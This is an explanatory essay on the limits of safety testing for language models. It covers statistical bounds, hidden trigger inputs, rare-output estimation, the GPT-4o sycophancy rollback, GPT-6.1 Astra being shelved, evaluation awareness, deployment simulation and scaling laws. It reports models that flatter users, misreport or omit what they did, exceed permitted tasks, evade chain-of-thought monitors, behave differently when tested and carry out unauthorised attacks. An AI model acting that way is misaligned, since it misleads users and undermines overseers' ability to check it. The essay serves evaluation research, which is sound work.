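The 3/n limit assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose testers write 100 questions and reword each one 30 times. If failure depends mainly on the underlying question, these 3,000 tests provide little more information than 100 would, and the limit should be close to 3 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent. Reusing a test set can also make the limit too low. Developers who find a failure, fix it and run the same questions again may see no failures because they have fitted the model to those questions.

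It also assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the questions in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow, then sold to someone who lives where it snows constantly. In the hospital, a model might fail on every question about newborns. If such questions make up 1 in 100,000 of the test pool, a test of 3,000 questions has a 97 per cent chance of including none of them. If they make up 1 in 10 on the children's ward, the model will get a tenth of the ward's questions wrong. Attackers deliberately break the assumption by searching for rare inputs that make the model fail.

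Srivastava proves how badly a tester can go wrong in cases like this. Imagine two models that answer identically except on certain trigger inputs, where one is safe and the other harmful. The triggers have probability ε in testing and δ in use, and L is how much worse the harmful model does on them, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tester draws m test inputs at random and sees only the answers, any method of estimating the risk in use has a worst-case average error of at least

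(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With the newborn figures and L = 1, that is 2.4 percentage points. The reason is that when no test hits a trigger, both models give the tester the same answers. Their true risks are 0 and 10 per cent, so any figure the tester reports is wrong by at least 5 percentage points for one of them.

This result depends largely on the assumptions that the two models agree perfectly away from the triggers and that the tester has no data from real use and cannot choose inputs. If the tester can choose inputs, Srivastava's lower bound becomes (εL/4)(1 − mε), which for the same figures is about two in a million, too small to be a concern. However, under standard cryptographic assumptions, outside testing can miss a deliberately hidden trigger altogether. Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst-case constructions and that ordinary trained models may not behave like them.

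The paper also claims that inspecting a model's internals avoids the barrier. But in that result, the inspector also gets samples from real use. An outside tester with the same samples could grade the answers and count the failures, so the comparison doesn't show that the advantage came from looking inside the model.

### Checking every input

Testers have to sample because there are too many possible prompts to try them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100 possible prompts of 100 tokens, or about 10^470. A computer that had run a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^27.

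The 10^470 possible prompts rule out exhaustive testing, but they don't weaken the hospital's claim about typical use. The 3/n formula depends on the number of tests, not the number of possible prompts, just as a pollster doesn't need a bigger sample for a bigger country. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish that nobody will ever send. But testing can't establish that a model *never* does something, because any untested prompt could trigger the behaviour.

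A mathematical proof could in principle cover every input at once, but several papers argue that Rice's theorem of 1953, or Turing's earlier result behind it, rules this out for AI. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program ever recommends a lethal dose. Given any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then recommends a lethal dose. The new program recommends the dose exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes, and Turing proved that no program can do that. Rice's theorem extends this to every property of input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses a reduction of this kind for arbitrary AI models, and *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies Rice's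 theorem to any AGI that is "Turing-complete", meaning able to carry out any computation given unlimited memory and time.

A fixed language model with a finite context reads at most a set number of tokens, performs a set amount of arithmetic for each, and stops at a maximum length, so it doesn't meet the theorem's assumptions. The question is decidable for such a model because running it on every permitted input would settle it, although this would take impractically long. The theorem also rules out only a checker that works for all programs, and people do prove things about particular ones. An agent that can run indefinitely and write to an ever-growing memory comes closer to the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem doesn't imply that nothing can be proved about any particular agent.

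The practical obstacle to verification is computing time. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that no known method handles every case without the running time exploding as the network grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The paper accepts that particular cases may still be easy and concludes only that we are unlikely to find a general procedure for certifying AI systems in open-ended use, which seems right. These results don't rule out estimating how often a behaviour occurs.

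### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures doesn't show how close a model came to failing. Two models may both pass 3,000 tests even though one came close to failing on dozens of prompts and the other on none. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measure this closeness by estimating the elicitation probability for each test prompt, which is the chance that the model's answer to that prompt shows the unwanted behaviour. They can sample many answers to the same prompt or, with less computation, calculate the probability the model gives to one particular bad answer.

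They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of prompts grows. In this invented example a tester has tried 1,000 prompts:

| Rank of prompt | Elicitation probability | As a power of ten | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | −4 | measured |
| Worst 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | −3 | measured |
| Worst 1 in 10,000 | 0.0056 | −2.25 | forecast |
| Worst 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | −1.69 | forecast |

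Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by 0.75, and the forecast assumes that every further tenfold step does the same. On that assumption, the worst prompt in a deployment with 100,000 prompts like these would succeed about one time in fifty.

The actual procedure, the Gumbel-tail method, fits a line through the ten highest values instead of two. It converts each elicitation probability p to a score ψ = −ln(−ln p) and fits

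ln S = aψ + b

where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ. Setting S to 1/n gives the score to expect from the worst of n prompts, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns that back into a probability. The reason for expecting a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and for one of them, the Gumbel, the line is straight. Jones and colleagues assume that this is the shape that applies.

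In their main experiment, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, each before and after instruction training, for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance. The researchers fitted the line on 100, 500 or 1,000 of them and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave a forecast that was too low 72 per cent of the time.

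The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the bell curve. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually decent but sometimes badly wrong. Most of these probabilities were tiny, though, and an error of that size matters less when the true probability is one in a billion than when it is one in ten.

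The method did better on larger probabilities. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 real answers to each of 10,000 requests and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were off by 0.17 on average. In 75 per cent of cases, they were right about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown under 100,000 different sets of standing instructions. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test sample had made the model favour the bad answer.

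Small risks on individual prompts also accumulate. If prompt i has elicitation probability p_i, the chance of at least one bad answer across n prompts is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n). With a hundred thousand prompts, each with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, that chance is 63 per cent.

Forecasts for real deployments depend on the line staying straight well beyond the range that has been tested. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but 1,000 tests and a billion messages are six apart. As they suggest, the longer forecast needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot, but it also assumes that the worst prompts in a billion are more extreme versions of the worst in a thousand. A failure with a separate cause, such as an odd phrase that occurs once in ten million messages, would not show up in the ten highest scores. The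 method also still assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, as its inventors acknowledge.

Later work needs fewer tests to measure rare behaviour, but it makes the choice of prompt distribution more awkward. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) steer successive tests towards increasingly severe behaviour while tracking how improbable each step was. They report usable estimates of the probability of severe waste of computing resources from as few as 200 evaluations on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The probabilities refer to prompts that a second language model generates from a mathematical recipe. They are therefore reproducible and useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a customer would meet the behaviour.

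### Estimates that use the network's internals

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024), then at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, propose another way to address the distribution problem. They suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give some probability, however small, to every input the model might receive in use. If every input is at most K times as probable in use as in the test distribution, the failure rate in use is at most K times the rate in testing. If K is a million, the test failure rate must be below one in 10^12 to guarantee fewer than one failure in a million uses. Nobody can run enough tests to establish that by counting failures, so the plan needs a way to estimate probabilities far below 1/n, where n is the number of test inputs.

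Wu and Hilton tested four ways of estimating the probability of a rare behaviour in very small language models with one, two and four layers. They chose a simple behaviour, in which the model's top choice for the next token is a particular target token. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and limited each method to roughly 65,536 runs. With that many runs, simply counting how often the target token came up would almost always give zero.

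Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution that favours the target token, then correct for the change. If an input has probability one in a million originally and one in a hundred after the change, each hit on it counts as a ten-thousandth of a hit, so the estimate is correct on average. Both methods choose which inputs to favour by computing from the weights how much each input token raises the target's score. One treats every position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

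The other two methods work without finding an input that produces the target. The cruder one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score. The other, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, records the list of numbers the model computes just before it scores the tokens. It splits each list into a part that points towards the target and a remainder. If the two parts vary independently, the first part from any run can be combined with the remainder from any other, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would have produced the target.

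The table gives Wu and Hilton's average losses, where lower is better:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internals | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The best result on the largest model is about as good as always guessing eleven times too high. Even that slightly overstates how well the methods would work in practice, because the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have.

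Searching for examples therefore beat extrapolating from the internals, and recombination got worse as the models grew. Taking more samples didn't help, which shows that the two parts weren't independent enough. Wu and Hilton still prefer the second approach in the long run, because a search can fail completely. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input irreversibly. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but someone who knows how the function works can easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the outputs as random. A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), returns to search. It breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones, just as multiplying nine probabilities of one in ten gives one in a billion, and it proposes a new scoring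 rule for comparing methods.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains what knowing a network's structure could add to sampling. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million, and an analyst can tell from the structure that they are independent. About 3 million samples are then enough to estimate a probability of 10^−18, whereas plain counting would need around 10^18. The group expects the real explanations to be as large as the network and perhaps as unreadable, so it wants an algorithm, rather than a person, to take such an explanation and compute the probability. If that worked, it would provide the derivation and prediction expected of a scientific account without anyone understanding the model.

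In May 2026 the group reported a case where reading the weights does beat sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every number in one layer feeds every number in the next. They estimated a network's average output over random inputs without running it. For a single step, suppose a number comes from a standard bell curve and the network replaces negative values with zero. Calculus gives the average as 0.399, while an estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. Their algorithm does a similar calculation for a whole layer at once. It tracks the averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics of the numbers in the layer, works out how the next layer changes them, and continues to the output.

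For a network with n numbers per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version reaches a given accuracy about n times faster than sampling, provided that n is large and the accuracy demanded is high. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 numbers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithm sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true value for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of samples the same arithmetic would buy. (It often took longer by the clock, since nobody had tuned the code for the hardware.)

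But these networks were untrained, with random weights. The algorithm works because the numbers in a random network stay close to a bell curve, and training can create the unusual patterns that the algorithm ignores. The group says that its method doesn't yet extend to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes the group's collection of tiny trained models, including one with 432 weights. The group would consider it a major research breakthrough to match random sampling on that model by reading its weights.

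## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Testing can miss common faults as well as rare ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release, and most of the results looked good, but users noticed the problem within days.

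OpenAI published two accounts of what happened, and outsiders have little other information. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter one, appeared on 29 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* followed on 2 May and was much franker.

### What OpenAI changed and what it checked

OpenAI updates a model by testing many small changes to the training separately, combining those that seem to help, and evaluating the result. In the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, OpenAI grades the model's answers with several reward signals. Some reward correct answers, and others reward answers that are safe or that users like. The weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory (information from a user's earlier conversations).

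OpenAI believes that each change looked beneficial alone but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As an invented example, suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 20 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.74 to 0.58. Suppose two changes each add 15 percentage points to that weight. Either change alone raises it to 35 per cent, and the frank answer still wins by 0.695 to 0.64, so testing them separately would reveal no problem. Together they raise it to 50 per cent, and the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65.

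This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Neither account describes an attempt to retrain the model with one change left out, the kind of experiment Rahimi and his colleagues had been asking for since 2018.

Before launch, OpenAI ran "offline evaluations", which tested the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new model and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them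 to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI launched the update anyway, beginning the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

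### Why the checks didn't stop it

OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and were researching emotional reliance. A simple test would have fixed this. A tester could show the model the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the verdicts.

A researcher who could list everything the update changed inside the model might have noticed a stronger tendency to please, even without looking for it, but nobody could produce such a list in 2025. A theory of training that predicted the effect of mixing reward signals would have been even more useful, because OpenAI would have known about the problem before training the model.

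The A/B test was flawed in a different way, because it measured users' approval. OpenAI had just trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then judged it partly by the same kind of ratings, so a good result was close to guaranteed and was weak evidence that the answers were good. Understanding the model's internals would not have changed what those users preferred. Asking independent judges whether the advice was sound, or asking the users again a few weeks later, might have exposed the problem. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

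The programmer Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be trusting its automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers who thought something was off, and OpenAI agrees that launching was "the wrong call". This is a bit easier to say in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers have the same feeling about updates that turn out fine, and if they have it about half of those updates, it is weak evidence. But the company could have delayed the launch to find out what the testers were reacting to. Even with interpretability or a larger test set, people would still have to decide whether to delay. OpenAI has since committed to treating behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good.

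On the whole, the episode is a better argument for measuring more behaviours than for understanding the model's internals, because the fault was obvious in its answers once people looked for it.

### Distribution shift

Some of OpenAI's tests also differed from the way people used ChatGPT. OpenAI says people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use hadn't been a main focus of its work. This kind of difference between tests and actual use is called a distribution shift. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the updated model gave flattering bad advice in 30 per cent of personal conversations and never elsewhere. If personal conversations make up 1 per cent of the tests but 10 per cent of real use, testers will measure a rate of 0.3 per cent while users meet a rate of 3 per cent.

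Real conversations can also differ from offline tests in length and history. A user may return every evening to a model with a memory of what they complained about the day before, whereas a test question usually isn't tied to any particular user. OpenAI found that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

But distribution shift can't be the whole explanation, because the A/B test used real people asking their own questions. OpenAI still missed the problem because it was recording the wrong thing about the answers. The hospital in the earlier example avoids this mistake because its pharmacists check the dose instead of asking whether the nurse was pleased with it.

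### A release that OpenAI's tests stopped

In September 2026 OpenAI's internal tests did find a problem before release. On 28 September the company said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without asking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

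Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved in another respect. It was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to slacken when a task got difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. As with GPT-4o, a quality that customers would welcome had improved while a less visible one got worse, but this time OpenAI was measuring both. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the preceding model, lists separate evaluations of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users about its coding work.

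This is good evidence that behavioural tests can stop a launch when testers know which behaviour to look for and managers act on the result. OpenAI gave up a planned product, so its statement deserves more credence than a routine assurance that a model is safe. It is weaker evidence that the tests predict behaviour in use. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the report doesn't identify them, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* points out. OpenAI never released the model, so nobody can compare the test results with its behaviour in use.

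OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Dishonest reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI had not released GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model presumably does better than the cancelled one, but OpenAI evidently treats this fault as a matter of degree.

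### When a model recognises a test

According to the same system card, GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra". Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently during it, so these results may not show how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The most detailed recent figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, and concern an older model, GPT-5.2. The researchers gave complete transcripts to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The model classed 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, and only 5.38 per cent of the real conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file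 named solution.py.

This shows that GPT-5.2 can tell a test from a real conversation when asked, but not whether it notices unprompted during a task. Williams and colleagues therefore examined the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. There, the model stated that it was being evaluated for alignment in 26.8 per cent of runs in tests for scheming and in 0.018 per cent of real conversations.

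Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* describes simulated hacking tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute gave to GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's usual safeguards. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unauthorised attack through software that the target depended on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The institute noted that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated might well attack more readily than it would in a real setting, so the true rate could be lower than the measured one as well as higher.

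Running more tests doesn't solve this. Srivastava's worst case was a model that misbehaves only on trigger inputs that testers almost never hit. An ordinary developer is in that position if the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test and nearly every test carries such a sign. OpenAI seems to accept the general point. In a 9 September correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, it wrote that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

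### Replaying real conversations

If tests fail because they are unlike real use, developers can build them from real conversations. Williams and colleagues do this with a method they call deployment simulation. They draw messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and include only users who allow their data to be used to improve the models. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point and have the new model replace the old model's reply. A grading model then checks each new reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. Once it is released, they grade real conversations in the same way to check the forecast.

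OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The replayed conversations also seemed realistic, since GPT-5.2 classed 5.12 per cent of them as tests, almost the same share as for genuine ones. The paper reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

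The researchers compared replaying with two cheaper methods. One uses "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The other uses the previous model's rates as its prediction. Where the real rate of a behaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, against 7 for the challenging prompts. The table shows how often replaying came closer than the other methods to GPT-5.4's actual rate.

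| Behaviours in GPT-5.4 | Closer than challenging prompts | Closer than assuming no change |
|---|---|---|
| Rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 4 of 4 | 8 of 11 |
| Rate changed by less | 2 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| All | 6 of 9 | 11 of 20 |

Over all 20 behaviours, replaying was no more accurate on average than assuming no change. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first row, because large changes matter most to a decision about release. That's reasonable, but nobody knows before release which behaviours belong in that row. A developer who sees a forecast of a large change can't be sure whether the model has changed or the simulation is inaccurate. The researchers fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts used an improvement to the method made after the model's release, so they didn't quite test the method under launch conditions.

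The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the model and conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors, and with a perfect one the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Distribution shift between releases therefore caused less error than one might have feared, though these releases were only months apart and the researchers don't expect the result to hold for a model with very different abilities.

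Agents are harder to replay because they act on files and websites that have since changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. Another model then compared real and simulated sessions. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

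OpenAI used a simulation of this kind before it released GPT-6 Astra. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol across more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI describes Astra as "better aligned" than Sol, yet in the AI Security Institute's hacking tasks Astra made unauthorised attacks more than four times as often. Both results can be right, because the first concerns ordinary coding work at OpenAI and the second concerns hacking exercises without safeguards. Calling Astra "better aligned" without stating the conditions hides that difference.

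Outside evaluators mostly can't do this sort of testing, because they don't have the conversations. Williams and colleagues tried substituting WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results were still useful. Even evaluators who have the conversations can't measure rare behaviour this way. OpenAI says that in these experiments the method couldn't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. The graders also rely on the chain of thought to detect some kinds of deception, and GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests, according to passages from the GPT-6.2 card quoted by thezvi.

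Replaying conversations would probably have caught the GPT-4o update if someone had thought to grade the replies for sycophancy, or if an open-ended search for new faults had found it. OpenAI runs such a search and says it would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. Flattery was common, so a modest sample would have been enough, and reviewers could have compared the old and new models' replies to the same troubled message. The method would have been less good at showing how the flattery affected people over time, because each replay stops after one reply and everything before that reply comes from a conversation with the old model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful gain from simulating further turns in their early experiments, but those experiments measured how often a model misbehaves, not how a person changes after weeks of agreement.

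## Scaling laws and the search for a theory of why training works

Developers can often forecast a large language model's average error at predicting text by first training much smaller models. The forecast relies on a scaling law, a fitted formula that nobody can yet derive from first principles. Scaling laws are probably the field's clearest success at predicting something without explaining it.

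### The formula

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average of −log p over the tokens of a text. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable (nobody can be sure which word follows "I went to the"). A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N weights, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. E, A, B, α and β all come from the fit.

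Hoffmann and colleagues wanted to know how to spend a fixed training budget. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer who doubles the model's size can afford only half as much text. At the best split, shifting a little of the budget from text to size, or back, no longer lowers the loss. Calculus turns this into a condition:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" (2022) concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, the researchers trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion weights but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

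Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) re-estimated the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered data for 240 of the training runs from a published graph, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. The table gives both sets of constants and shows the formula worked out for Chinchilla.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
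| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.3392 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.2849 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Extra loss from limited size, A/N^α | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited text, B/D^β | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss L | 1.92 | 1.97 |

A loss of 1.97 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14 per cent. The two fits nearly agree on the total loss but divide it differently, and the recommended balance between model size and training text depends on that division. With the 2024 constants, both sides of the budget condition come to about 0.028 for Chinchilla, so its size and text were well matched. With the 2022 constants, they come to 0.029 and 0.041, which implies that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, at about 70 tokens per weight. It was trained on 20, the ratio that two other methods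 in the 2022 paper supported, and the re-estimate also gives about 20.

The discrepancy came from a bug in the fitting program, which averaged the errors instead of summing them and so stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the paper's lead authors confirmed this. The bug also made the margin of error so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' calculation, justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. The mistake would have been easier to notice if a theory had predicted the exponents.

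An earlier fit had misled developers more seriously. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times the computing budget to make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by about the same factor, a little over three. They attributed part of the disagreement to the way the earlier team had adjusted the step size during training, which made short runs look worse than they needed to. Both teams had found smooth curves, so smoothness alone was no guarantee that the advice was right. (Even the ratio of 20 is best only for the cost of training. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers often train a small model on far more text than this because a small model is cheaper to run.)

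### Forecasting GPT-4

The best-known forecast of this kind appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula L = aC^b + c, where L is the final loss and C is the amount of computation, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation planned for GPT-4. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any of its results, OpenAI very accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. This accuracy mattered commercially because nobody can afford to train a model of that size several times just to find good settings.

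Extrapolating across a factor of 10,000 is impressive, but OpenAI withheld the model's size, data and training method, so nobody outside the company can repeat the prediction. OpenAI had also worked hard to develop training methods that behave the same way at every size, and forecasts made without that preparation can be worse. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula fits their own runs well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in computation grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a modified formula that extrapolates more accurately in most of the paper's comparisons, so the form of the law isn't settled.

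Whether researchers can detect a scaling law also depends on how carefully they tune the training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with 4 million to 268 million weights and varied the settings that developers choose by hand, such as the step size. They couldn't see a scaling law when they tried only four combinations of settings per model size. It became visible with 64 combinations and accurate with 256, because a scaling law describes the best result achievable at each size, and small models rarely reach it by luck. About 8 per cent of the combinations came close to the best result for the smallest models, compared with 28 per cent at 134 million weights. The researchers still advise caution about extrapolated numbers, since small errors compound.

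Loss also falls slowly as computation increases. According to the survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit a simple power law, without the constant E, find that loss is roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is computation. Ten times the computation therefore lowers the loss by about 11 per cent.

### From average loss to particular abilities

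The average loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, which is what users care about. If one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and learning arithmetic cuts the loss on those tokens from 2 to 0, the average loss falls by only 0.0002, so a forecast of the average loss could be right to three decimal places without showing whether the model can add.

The way people score a task can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task requires ten correct tokens in a row. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.5 succeeds about 0.1 per cent of the time. At 0.8 it succeeds about 11 per cent of the time, and at 0.95 about 60 per cent. Researchers call abilities that seem to appear abruptly in larger models "emergent". Some of these abilities look gradual under a finer measure, but others don't.

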